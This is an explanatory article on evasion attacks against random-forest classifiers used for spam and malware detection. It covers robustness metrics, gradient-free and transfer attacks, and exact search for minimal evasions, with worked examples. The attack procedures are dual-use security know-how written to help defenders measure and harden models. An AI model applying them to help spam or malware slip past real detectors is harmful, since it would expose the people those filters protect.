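# Securing random forests against evasion attacks through tree structure and parameters

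## How random forests classify, and what an evasion attack is

A random forest is a machine-learning model that classifies an input, such as an email or a program file, by combining the predictions of many decision trees. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, gave the method its name and usual form, and it has since become a standard tool for tabular data. Companies also use such models to catch spam and malware, whose creators benefit when the model misclassifies them. An evasion attack changes an input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it. By 2004, spammers were defeating simple filters this way by adding words typical of legitimate mail.

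The size of the change an attacker needs depends on where the tests in the trees lie and on how many trees the change affects. The settings that the forest's builder chooses partly determine both.

### A single decision tree

An attribute, or feature, is one measured property of an input, such as the number of links in an email or the share of its characters that are dollar signs. A decision tree is a branching series of tests on attributes. Each test, or split, compares one attribute with a fixed threshold and sends the input left if the attribute's value is at or below the threshold and right if it is above. The input starts at the first test, the root, and moves down until it reaches an end point, a leaf. Every input that reaches a given leaf gets the same prediction, normally the most common class among the training examples that ended there.

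To grow a tree, the training algorithm tries every attribute and every useful threshold and keeps the split that best separates the classes. A common measure is Gini impurity. Buijs (2020), in *Improving the robustness of decision trees in security-sensitive setting*, defines it as the sum of f(1 − f) over the classes, where f is the fraction of examples in the group that belong to the class. A group with only spam scores 0, and a group that is half spam and half legitimate scores 0.5. The value of a split is the impurity before it minus the average impurity of the two groups after it, weighted by group size.

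Suppose that the training data consist of ten emails, five legitimate and five spam, so that the impurity at the root is 0.5. Two splits compete:

| Split | Left group | Right group | Impurity after the split | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar signs at most 0.5% of characters | 4 legitimate, 1 spam | 1 legitimate, 4 spam | 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.32 | 0.18 |
| At most 3 links | 5 legitimate, 2 spam | 0 legitimate, 3 spam | 0.7 × 0.41 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.29 | 0.21 |

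The algorithm chooses the split on links. The right group is pure, so it becomes a leaf, and the search starts again on the seven emails in the left group. The calculation uses only the number of emails on each side of the threshold, not their distance from it. A spam email with four links therefore counts as fully separated, even though its author could move it into the left group by deleting one link.

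Each leaf therefore covers a box in the space of attributes, and the prediction is constant inside the box, so a tree has no gradient for an attacker to follow. To change the prediction, an attacker must move at least one attribute across a threshold, and the smallest such change puts it just past the threshold.

### From trees to a forest

A single large tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training data. Breiman's remedy was to grow many trees and randomize each one in two ways. First, each tree trains on its own bootstrap sample, which the algorithm makes by drawing N examples with replacement from the N training examples. Some examples therefore appear several times, and about a third do not appear at all. Training on such samples and combining the results is called bagging. Second, at every split the algorithm draws a small random set of attributes and chooses the best split using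 only those. In Breiman's version, each tree grows to its full size without pruning.

The gain in accuracy can be large. On a standard set of letter images with 16 attributes, Breiman estimated that the individual trees misclassified 19.8% of examples on average, while a forest of 100 such trees misclassified 3.5%. He explained this with an upper bound on the forest's error:

error ≤ ρ(1 − s²) / s²

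Here s is the strength of the trees, the correct class's average lead in vote share over its nearest rival, and ρ is the average correlation between the trees. With s = 0.6 and ρ = 0.2 the bound is 0.36, and halving the correlation halves it. Breiman thought the bound was probably loose, but it explains why a forest can benefit from trees that are individually a little worse, provided that they make different mistakes. However, the bound applies to the average error on inputs from the same source as the training data, so it does not cover inputs that an attacker chooses deliberately.

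In Breiman's forest, each tree casts one vote and the class with the most votes wins. scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, instead averages the trees' class probabilities. Each tree's probabilities are the class proportions among the training examples in the leaf that the input reaches. The two rules can disagree. If three trees give an email spam probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, majority voting classifies it as legitimate, but averaging gives 0.57 and classifies it as spam. When all trees grow until each leaf contains only one class, every probability is 0 or 1 and the rules agree. The difference matters to an attacker facing shallower trees, because lowering one tree's spam probability from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the average without changing that tree's vote.

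Under majority voting, the vote margin is the natural measure of how secure a single answer is against lost votes. It is the number of votes the winning class has beyond what it needs to win. In a forest of 101 trees, a class needs 51 votes. If 70 trees vote "spam", the margin is 19, and the spammer must change the votes of at least 20 trees. One change to an email may change many votes at once if those trees all test the same attribute.

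### The settings, and what people usually tune them for

Four settings control the structure of the forest that an attacker tries to evade. *Hyperparameters and Tuning Strategies for Random Forest* (Probst, Wright and Boulesteix, 2018) lists the usual values for some of them, and scikit-learn's *RandomForestClassifier* has similar defaults.

| Setting | What it controls | Usual value for classification |
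|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth, or maximum number of leaves | How many tests lie between root and leaf, or how many end points a tree may have | No limit |
| Number of trees | How many votes or probabilities the forest combines | 100 in scikit-learn; 500 or 1,000 in the list by Probst and colleagues |
| Number of attributes tried per split | How many randomly drawn attributes compete at each test | The square root of the number of attributes |
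| Attributes open to each tree | Which attributes a tree may test anywhere | All of them |

Sampling attributes at each split is easy to confuse with the random subspace method. When the algorithm samples at each split, it draws a new set of attributes for every test, so with 100 attributes and ten tried per split, a deep tree can end up using most of the 100. Under the random subspace method, the algorithm draws one set of attributes for the whole tree, and changes to any other attribute cannot affect that tree.

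People normally set these values for clean accuracy, the share of inputs that the forest classifies correctly without an attack, and the advice described here does not consider attackers. The advice that Probst and colleagues review also treats computing time as a second concern. Adding trees almost never makes the forest worse, and the first 100 often bring the largest gain. Trying fewer attributes per split makes the trees less alike and allows splits on moderately influential attributes where stronger ones would otherwise be chosen, but it also makes each tree weaker on average. When only a few attributes out of many are informative, trying more per split works better, and *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) describes trying all of them as the conservative choice. Fully grown trees often give good results, according to scikit-learn's documentation.

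A forest that is very accurate on unaltered inputs can still be easy to evade. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, trained a forest of 80 trees, up to 22 tests deep, to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. It misclassified 0.20% of the test images, about four out of 1,990. They then took 100 images that every model in their comparison classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each that would cause an error. The forest and a model of 1,000 boosted trees were the easiest to evade. (In boosting, the algorithm grows trees one after another, each correcting the sum of the earlier ones.) A third model, which combined sixty linear classifiers, also had an error of 0.20% but was harder to evade. The researchers used an exact solver on all three, so a weaker attack on the third model cannot explain the difference. However, they tested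 only one forest on one pair of digits, and they tuned every model on the test images, so the error rates are somewhat optimistic.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and budget

An evasion attack happens after training and does not change the model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the model by tampering with its training data, for instance by adding mislabelled emails to the set the filter learns from. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks first by the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and then by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A forest that resists evasion may have no protection against poisoning, which requires different defences.

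An evasion attacker wants the classifier to give a wrong answer, either any wrong answer or a particular one. With two classes, these goals are the same. In security, attackers usually want only one kind of error. Spammers want spam to pass as legitimate, while senders of legitimate mail don't want it blocked. Buijs therefore studied attackers who change only malicious inputs.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the forest. In a white-box attack, the attacker has every tree, including its thresholds and leaves. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers. Many real attackers fall between these extremes. For example, a malware author may know which attributes a scanner measures, and perhaps some of its training data, but has never seen the trees. White-box tests are still useful to a defender because they show the worst case, which does not depend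 on keeping the model secret.

The attack budget is the most that the attacker may change an input. It should also reflect which attributes the attacker can change. A spammer controls the text of a message but not when the recipient's server logs its arrival, and it makes little sense to call a forest vulnerable to changes that nobody can make.

### What the distances mean

Four distances are in common use for stating a budget. Each corresponds to a different idea of what costs the attacker effort.

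| Distance | Definition | What a limit on it allows |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of attributes changed | The spammer may alter a few properties of the message, each by any amount |
| L1 | Sum of the sizes of the changes | The spammer has a fixed total of rewriting to spend, on one property or on many |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of the squared changes | Many small adjustments cost less than one large adjustment with the same total |
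| L-infinity | Largest single change | Every property may shift, but none by more than a fixed amount |

If a spammer raises one attribute by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.4, the L0 distance is 2, the L1 distance 0.7, the L2 distance 0.5 and the L-infinity distance 0.4. L0 counts how many attributes change and ignores by how much, so it fits an attacker who can change an attribute by any amount, for instance by padding a message with harmless text. Kantchelian and colleagues also allow each attribute its own weight, which suits a malware author who can easily add an unused function but can't easily remove a necessary one.

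Malware detectors often record yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a program calls a given system function. For these, L1 equals L0 because every change has size 1, and L-infinity is useless because the distance is 1 however many attributes change. For numerical attributes, the distance can depend on the units. Measuring email length in words instead of thousands of words multiplies its contribution to the L1 distance by a thousand, yet a tree with its threshold rescaled to match classifies emails the same way. A budget in L1, L2 or L-infinity therefore means little without the scale of the attributes.

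The calculations above change only a row of numbers, but a malware author also has to produce a working program with those numbers. Some combinations are impossible, and others would break the malware.

### Three measures of robustness

For a model c and an input x that it classifies correctly, the minimal evasion distance is the smallest distance d(x, x′) from x to an input x′ that c classifies differently. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model classifies correctly both unchanged and under every attack within the budget. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that an attack causes the model to misclassify. Researchers usually attack only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack.

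These measures can put two models in opposite orders. Take five invented spam emails and let the distance be L0, the number of attributes changed:

| Email | Model A: fewest changes to evade | Model B: fewest changes to evade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Already wrong |
| 2 | 1 | Already wrong |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 |

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
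| Mean minimal evasion distance, correct emails only | 2.2 | 6.0 | B |
| Robust accuracy, budget of 2 changes | 60% | 40% | A |
| Attack success rate, budget of 2 changes | 40% | 33% | B |

Model B has the lower attack success rate because the rate excludes its two errors, although those emails reach the inbox without any attack. Its high mean comes from emails 4 and 5, which would need far more than the two changes this spammer can make. Model A is the better filter against that spammer. If the spammer can make three changes, model A stops none of the emails and model B still stops two, so robust accuracy also favours B. Kantchelian and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing models only on images that all of them classified correctly. This makes the distances comparable, but clean errors have to be reported separately.

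Another weakness of the attack success rate is that it depends on the attack used. If a search finds no successful change to an email, either none exists within the budget or the search was too poor to find it. A weak attack therefore produces a low success rate even on a fragile forest, and robust accuracy calculated from the same attack is too high. Finding the true figure requires either an exact search for the smallest successful change or certification, which proves that no attack within the budget can change the model's answer on a given input.

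## Why gradient attacks fail on trees, and attacks that need only the model's answers

Many evasion attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error grows as each attribute increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every attribute by the full budget in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Neither method works directly on a random forest, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can still evade a forest without a gradient, and some methods need only the forest's answers.

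### A forest's score is a staircase

For example, a forest might have three trees that all test the same attribute, the percentage of an email's characters that are dollar signs. Each tree has one threshold and two leaves.

| Tree | Threshold | Spam probability at or below it | Spam probability above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The forest averages the three probabilities and answers "spam" when the average exceeds 0.5. The thresholds cut the attribute into four intervals:

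| Dollar signs | Forest's spam score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 0.20 | Legitimate |
| Above 1%, at most 2% | 0.43 | Legitimate |
| Above 2%, at most 3% | 0.67 | Spam |
| Above 3% | 0.80 | Spam |

A spam email scores 0.67 whether it has 2.5%, 2.6% or 2.7% dollar signs, and the slope at 2.6% is exactly zero. FGSM multiplies the budget by the sign of the slope, so it leaves the email unchanged. At 2% the score jumps from 0.43 to 0.67, so the slope there does not exist.

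An attacker could try to estimate the slope by changing the attribute a little and dividing the change in score by the size of the step. At 2.6%, a step of 0.01 percentage points gives an estimate of 0. At 2.005%, a downward step of the same size crosses the threshold and gives about 23 per percentage point. The estimate depends on whether the step crosses a threshold, and most small steps do not.

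With more attributes, the intervals become boxes. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, and the boxes of these leaves overlap in another box. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) uses this fact. While the input stays inside the shared box, no tree changes its prediction, so the combined output cannot change, whether it comes from votes, averaged probabilities or the sums that boosted trees calculate.

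### A missing gradient adds no distance

The email in the example gets through once its share of dollar signs falls from 2.6% to 2%. A smooth model could replace the forest, with a spam score of 1/(1 + e^(2 − x)), where x is the percentage of dollar signs. At 2.6%, this model's score is 0.65 and its slope is 0.23, so a gradient attacker can tell that removing dollar signs lowers the score. The score reaches 0.5 at 2%, which is the same boundary as the forest's. The email is therefore 0.6 percentage points from the boundary in both models, and the forest only makes the right direction harder to find.

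Researchers call this gradient masking when it makes a defence look stronger than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), use the term "shattered gradients" for gradients that do not exist or are incorrect, for example because the model is not differentiable. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a sign of gradient masking is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail. A white-box attacker, who has the whole model, can do everything that a black-box attacker can do with only its answers, so a white-box attack that performs worse must be missing changes to the input that fool the model.

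### Attacking a substitute model

An attacker can work around the missing gradient by attacking a substitute model. The attacker sends inputs to the forest, records its answers, and trains a neural network or another differentiable model to imitate them. A gradient attack on this substitute produces altered inputs, which the attacker submits to the forest. The method works when the two models make similar mistakes, a property called transferability.

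Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, showed that inputs altered to fool one model can also fool very different kinds of model. On images of handwritten digits, a single decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the examples made to fool logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. They also trained substitutes for commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries to each. Inputs altered to fool the substitutes fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94% of the time.

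Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, tried the method on a random forest that detects malware. The forest had 200 trees with a maximum depth of 15 and used 30 attributes of Windows program files. The substitute, a small neural network trained on the forest's answers, classified 74.0% of the test files correctly, against 88.2% for the forest. The budget limited how much each attribute could change, measured in that attribute's standard deviations.

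| Budget (standard deviations) | Forest's errors under transferred FGSM | Forest's errors under transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.0% |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% |

These rates include the 11.8% of files that the forest misclassified before the attack. FGSM therefore added only about seven percentage points at the smallest budget and about 41 at a budget of 0.15.

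Alevcan and colleagues suggest that PGD did worse because it fits its changes too closely to the substitute. Another possible reason is that PGD's changes were on average 21% shorter than FGSM's in L2 distance. A forest's output can change only when an attribute crosses a threshold, and longer changes may cross more thresholds however well they fit the substitute. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

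The measured FGSM error rate fell slightly, by 0.2 points, when the budget grew from 0.15 to 0.20. Every change allowed at 0.15 is still allowed at 0.20, so the true error rate under attack cannot fall as the budget grows. The attack therefore misses some successful changes.

The success of transfer varies a good deal between applications, so an attacker cannot count on it. Defenders still cannot rule it out, because *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that FGSM examples made on logistic regression fooled a random forest for credit card fraud 94% of the time.

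### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, replaced the model's score with a quantity that does change gradually. They choose a direction θ from the original input x₀ and measure how far they must go before the answer changes:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ f(x₀)

Here f is the model's answer and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The attacker needs only the predicted class to measure g. A coarse search finds a point with a different answer, and bisection then narrows down the crossing by repeatedly testing the midpoint. Suppose the attacker already knows that the forest accepts the email with 2.6% dollar signs when that share is lowered to 1.0%, a distance of 1.6 percentage points.

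| Distance tried | Dollar signs | Answer | The boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.8% | Legitimate | 0 and 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 2.2% | Spam | 0.4 and 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | Legitimate | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | Spam | 0.5 and 0.6 |

Four queries reduce the uncertainty from 1.6 to 0.1, and each further query halves it again.

With several attributes, the attacker must also find the best direction. Suppose that a second attribute has no effect near this email. Moving straight towards the threshold takes 0.6 units, but moving at an angle of 45 degrees to that line takes 0.6/cos 45°, or 0.85. At 40 degrees the distance is 0.78. Turning the direction slightly changes the distance slightly, even though the forest's score is flat on both sides of the boundary. Cheng and colleagues therefore try small random turns u, and estimate the gradient of g as

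[g(θ + βu) − g(θ)] / β × u

with β = 0.005. They average this over 20 random turns, move θ in the direction that shortens the distance, and repeat.

The tests used boosted trees, not random forests. On HIGGS, a particle physics data set, the average L2 distance was 0.346 after about 4,200 queries and 0.170 after about 29,600. Stopping at 4,200 queries would have overstated the model's robustness, giving about twice the distance. On handwritten digits, a similar increase in queries reduced the distance only from 0.611 to 0.551.

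The method can also get stuck. Cheng and colleagues proved that it converges when the boundary is smooth, but a forest's boundary consists of flat faces that meet at corners. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three trees and two attributes in which an attack that follows the boundary stops even though a closer point exists, because the path to that point along the boundary first leads farther from the original input.

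### Random search on scores

If the model also returns its class probabilities, the attacker can try random changes and keep those that help. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), designed for images, works this way. At each step, the algorithm randomly changes part of the input and trims the result to fit the budget. It then subtracts the highest score of any other class from the score of the correct class, and keeps the change only if this difference has fallen. The search ends when the model gives a wrong answer or the queries run out.

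In the L-infinity version, the changed attributes normally move by the full budget. This suits trees, because a large move can cross a threshold that a tiny test step would miss. With a budget of 0.7 percentage points, the search might first raise the example email's share of dollar signs from 2.6% to 3.3%. That raises the spam score to 0.80, so the algorithm rejects the change. Lowering the share to 1.9% reduces the score to 0.43, and the email gets through. With a budget of 0.5 points, the search fails because the boundary is 0.6 points away.

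In a larger forest, one change may affect only a few trees and lower the average spam probability from perhaps 0.80 to 0.77. The answer is still "spam", so an attacker who sees only the class can't tell that the change helped, while one who sees the probabilities can keep it and build on it. The search can still miss a successful change, for instance when a full-sized move jumps over a narrow box in which the forest's answer is wrong.

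The "square" in the name refers to blocks of neighbouring pixels, which Andriushchenko and colleagues chose because neural networks for images are especially sensitive to them. Neighbouring columns in a table of email attributes are usually not related in the way neighbouring pixels are, so there is less reason to use blocks there.

### Forests, boosted trees and neural networks under five attacks

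In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) compared gradient and gradient-free attacks on four cybersecurity data sets. They trained random forests and XGBoost boosted trees on all four data sets, and a small neural network on the first two.

| Data set | Task | Inputs used | Attributes | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URL | Phishing pages | 10,000 | 48 | 200 trees, depth 12 | 200 trees, depth 6 |
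| UNSW-NB15 | Network intrusion | 82,332 | 43 | 200 trees, depth 12 | 200 trees, depth 6 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Attacks on connected devices | 40,000 | 10 | 100 trees, depth 8 | 100 trees, depth 5 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Attacks in encrypted traffic | 20,000 | 83 | 100 trees, depth 8 | 100 trees, depth 5 |

The depths are maximum values. The attack budget ran from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations in L-infinity distance, in ten steps. Rajhans and Khawarev summarize each attack with a Robustness Index, the model's average accuracy over this range of budgets. A model with an index of 0.8 can therefore have a much lower accuracy at the largest budget.

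The neural network was attacked with FGSM and PGD, and the trees with three black-box methods. ZOO estimates the gradient from small changes to each attribute. Square Attack searches at random, with 150 queries per input. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted class and alternates between bisection and estimating the boundary's direction. ZOO and Square Attack were tested on 300 inputs, and HopSkipJump on 120.

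| Data set and model | Clean accuracy | Index under ZOO | Index under HopSkipJump | Index under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
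| NF-ToN-IoT, XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021, random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

(For the forest on UNSW-NB15, two later passages of the paper give 0.949 under ZOO. A separate baseline measurement of 0.809 supports the figure in the table.)

Square Attack did the most damage in all eight rows. On the phishing data, XGBoost appears almost untouched under ZOO, but its average accuracy under Square Attack was 0.362. ZOO did not fail for lack of queries. It used 20 queries per attribute plus another 20, or 980 per input and budget on the phishing data. When Rajhans and Khawarev raised the number of steps from 20 to 200 in a separate test, the index for XGBoost stayed at 0.920. Across five random seeds, the gap between the two attacks on XGBoost averaged 0.534 to 0.575, depending on the data set.

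ZOO worked better on the random forests than on XGBoost, possibly because the forests' trees were deeper. A tree of depth 12 can hold up to 4,095 tests and a tree of depth 6 only 63, so a small step may be more likely to cross a threshold in the forest. The study did not vary depth separately, so this explanation is a guess. Rajhans and Khawarev instead attribute the difference to the smoother boundaries that come from averaging, but a forest's output is also constant inside each box, and XGBoost combines just as many trees.

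Whether the forest or XGBoost was harder to evade depended on the dataset. Under Square Attack, the forest was clearly harder to evade on the phishing dataset and slightly harder on NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021. On UNSW-NB15 it was easier to evade than XGBoost, and its accuracy was close to zero at budgets above 0.167. Tested with HopSkipJump alone, the same forest would have had an index of 0.844.

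On phishing, the neural network had a clean accuracy of 0.857, and its index was 0.610 under FGSM and 0.725 under PGD. On UNSW-NB15, its clean accuracy was 0.774, and its index was 0.692 under FGSM and 0.733 under PGD. PGD was weaker largely because its ten steps of 0.01 could move an attribute by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget. In a separate test on UNSW-NB15, PGD with steps of 0.10 lowered the index to 0.674, compared with 0.713 for FGSM. These figures do not show whether neural networks or forests are more robust, because no attack was run on both.

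The attacks could also produce inputs that cannot exist. A yes-or-no attribute that is 1 for half of all pages has a standard deviation of 0.5, so an attack with the largest budget can change it from 0 to 0.15, a value that no page has. In network traffic, byte counts and packet counts constrain each other. A real attacker may therefore be unable to make some of the changes that succeeded, so the models may look weaker than they are.

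### How weak attacks overstate robustness

Any attack can miss changes that would fool the model, so the accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. For a forest, that limit can be far above the true value if every attack used needs a gradient. For example, FGSM applied directly to a forest leaves the inputs unchanged, so the measured accuracy is the same as the clean accuracy.

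Transfer attacks give more information, but their results depend on the substitute model. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) tests a random forest this way, using FGSM and PGD examples made on a neural network. If such examples fail, the forest may be robust, or the network may have its decision boundary in a different place. Examples made on a network also rarely target the forest's thresholds, so they can miss a very small change that crosses one.

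Combining attacks gives a tighter upper limit on robust accuracy. Suppose that a forest classifies 95 of 100 emails correctly. A transfer attack fools it on 30 of those, random search fools it on 50, and 22 emails are in both groups. Together the attacks fool the forest on 58 emails, so robust accuracy is at most 37%, compared with a limit of 65% from the transfer attack alone.

Even good black-box attacks often change an input more than evasion requires. Zhang and colleagues compared several of them with an exact search through the trees, which finds the true minimal evasion distance. On boosted trees for handwritten digits, HopSkipJump found changes 8.4 times as large as the minimum in L-infinity distance, and Cube, a random search on scores, found changes 4 times as large. Cube was the only black-box attack they ran on random forests, where its average changes were closer to the minimum,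 at 1.04 to 2.4 times as large across nine data sets. The largest ratio was on breast cancer data scaled from 0 to 1, where Cube's average distance was 0.797 and the true minimum averaged 0.332.

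## Attacks that search the trees themselves

An attacker who has the trees can read the thresholds and leaves instead of guessing at them through queries. Finding the smallest change to an input that causes a misclassification is easy for a single tree but hard in the worst case for a forest. The attacker can run an exact search, which may take minutes or longer per input, or a faster search that sometimes returns a larger change than necessary.

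### The cheapest leaf of a single tree

Suppose a tree tests only the number of links and the number of exclamation marks in an email. A spam email has 5 links and 6 exclamation marks, and the spammer wants it to reach a leaf that predicts "legitimate".

| Leaf | Emails that reach it | Prediction | Change needed | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most 3 links, at most 4 exclamation marks | Legitimate | Remove 2 links and 2 exclamation marks | 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
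| 2 | At most 3 links, more than 4 exclamation marks | Spam | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | More than 3 links, at most 3 exclamation marks | Legitimate | Remove 3 exclamation marks | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | More than 3 links, more than 3 exclamation marks | Spam | None, the email is here | – | – | – | – |

Leaf 3 is the cheapest target in L0 and L1 distance, and leaf 1 is the cheapest in L2 and L-infinity.

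Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, give the general rule. A leaf accepts values of each attribute above some lower limit l and up to some upper limit r, either of which may be infinite. For an input with value x, the change needed in that attribute is

- 0 if x is already between the limits,
- x − r if x is too high,
- l − x if x is too low, plus the smallest possible step, because the value must end up above l.

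Within a single leaf, each attribute can be changed independently of the others, so making each of these changes gives the nearest point in the leaf's box under all four distances. Comparing all the leaves takes one pass through the tree, in time proportional to the number of nodes.

### Why a forest is harder

With many trees, the attacker has to choose a leaf in each tree, and one email must be able to reach all of them. Take a forest of three small trees and the same spam email with 5 links and 6 exclamation marks:

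| Tree | Votes "legitimate" when the email has | Cheapest way to win its vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most 4 links | Remove 1 link |
| 2 | More than 6 links | Add 2 links |
| 3 | At most 2 exclamation marks | Remove 4 exclamation marks |

All three trees vote "spam", and the spammer needs to flip two of them. Trees 1 and 2 need the smallest changes individually, but they can't both be flipped, because one requires at most 4 links and the other more than 6. So the spammer has to flip tree 3 and one of the others. The smallest change that does this removes one link and four exclamation marks, an L1 distance of 5.

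Leaves are compatible when their boxes overlap. Chen and colleagues show that checking every pair of leaves is enough to establish that a whole set is compatible. On any attribute, the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit come from at most two of the leaves. If those two leaves overlap, some value of that attribute lies within the limits of every leaf.

For example, suppose three leaves accept emails with more than 0 and up to 4 links, more than 2 and up to 6, and more than 3 and up to 9. The highest lower limit is 3 and the lowest upper limit is 4, so an email with 4 links can reach all three leaves.

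The number of combinations is still a problem. K trees with n leaves each can have up to n^K combinations, so ten trees with eight leaves each can have up to about 1.1 billion. Chen and colleagues prove that the time needed for an exact check grows no faster than the smaller of n^K and (2Kn)^d, where d is the number of attributes. For the same ten trees, the second expression is only 25,600 with two attributes, but far more than 1.1 billion with the 784 pixels of a small image.

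A defender can get a quick partial answer by ignoring the conflicts between trees. If the spammer may change each count by at most 1, only tree 1 can change its vote, so the email stays in the spam folder. If the limit is 2, trees 1 and 2 can each change their votes, so this check can't rule out an evasion, although none exists. When the check does rule one out, the result is always correct.

### The reduction from 3-SAT

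Kantchelian and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also quickly solve many other problems that are thought to be hard. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables with "or", such as "A or not B or C".

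The proof turns any 3-SAT problem into a set of trees. Each variable becomes an attribute, and a value above 0.5 means "true". Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables one after another. The clause "A or not B or C" is false only when A is false, B is true and C is false, so exactly one path through its tree corresponds to a false clause. If the problem has 13 clauses, the leaf at the end of that path has the value −13, and every other leaf has the value 1.

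If all the clauses are true, the trees add up to 13. If one is false, they add up to 12 − 13 = −1, and each additional false clause lowers the sum further. So some input gets a positive score exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A fast method for finding such an input for any set of trees would therefore solve any 3-SAT problem fast.

Leaf values of −13 and 1 suit models that add up the outputs of their trees, but in a voting forest each tree has only one vote. The argument still works if each of the 13 clause trees votes "yes" when its clause is true, and 12 added trees always vote "no". A "yes" majority then requires 13 of 25 votes, so every clause has to be true.

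NP-completeness means that no method can be fast on every possible forest (unless P = NP), but it does not make any particular forest safe. The search may still be easy on a forest trained on real data.

### The exact method

Kantchelian and colleagues express the search for the smallest change as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimizes a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints and requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. Standard software can solve it.

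They illustrate the method with one tree and two attributes, x₀ and x₁. The tree first tests whether x₀ < 2. If so, it tests whether x₀ < 1, and otherwise it tests whether x₁ < 1.

| Leaf | Inputs that reach it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₀ < 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 ≤ x₀ < 2 | 1 |
| 3 | x₀ ≥ 2 and x₁ < 1 | −1 |
| 4 | x₀ ≥ 2 and x₁ ≥ 1 | 2 |

(The caption of the paper's drawing gives leaf 3 the value 1, but the constraint in the text uses −1. The answer below is the same either way.)

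The input is (0, 3). It reaches leaf 1 and scores −2, and the attacker wants a score of at least 0.

The program has one variable for each threshold. p₀ is 1 if x₀ < 2 and 0 otherwise, p₁ does the same for x₀ < 1, and p₂ for x₁ < 1. It also has one variable for each leaf, l₁ to l₄, which is 1 if the input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. The constraints tie these variables together:

| Constraint | Meaning |
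|---|---|
| p₁ ≤ p₀ | A value below 1 is also below 2 |
| l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1 | The input reaches exactly one leaf |
| l₁ + l₂ = p₀ = 1 − (l₃ + l₄) | The root's test decides between leaves 1 and 2 and leaves 3 and 4 |
| l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂ | Leaf 1 needs x₀ < 1, and leaf 2 needs x₀ ≥ 1 |
| l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄ | Leaf 3 needs x₁ < 1, and leaf 4 needs x₁ ≥ 1 |
| −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0 | The model misclassifies the changed input |

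For the squared L2 distance, the program minimizes

4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂

The weights reproduce the cost of moving each attribute into each interval. Leaving x₀ below 1 costs 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, moving it to 1 costs 4 − 3 = 1, and moving it to 2 costs 4. Lowering x₁ from 3 to just below 1 adds 4 to the cost.

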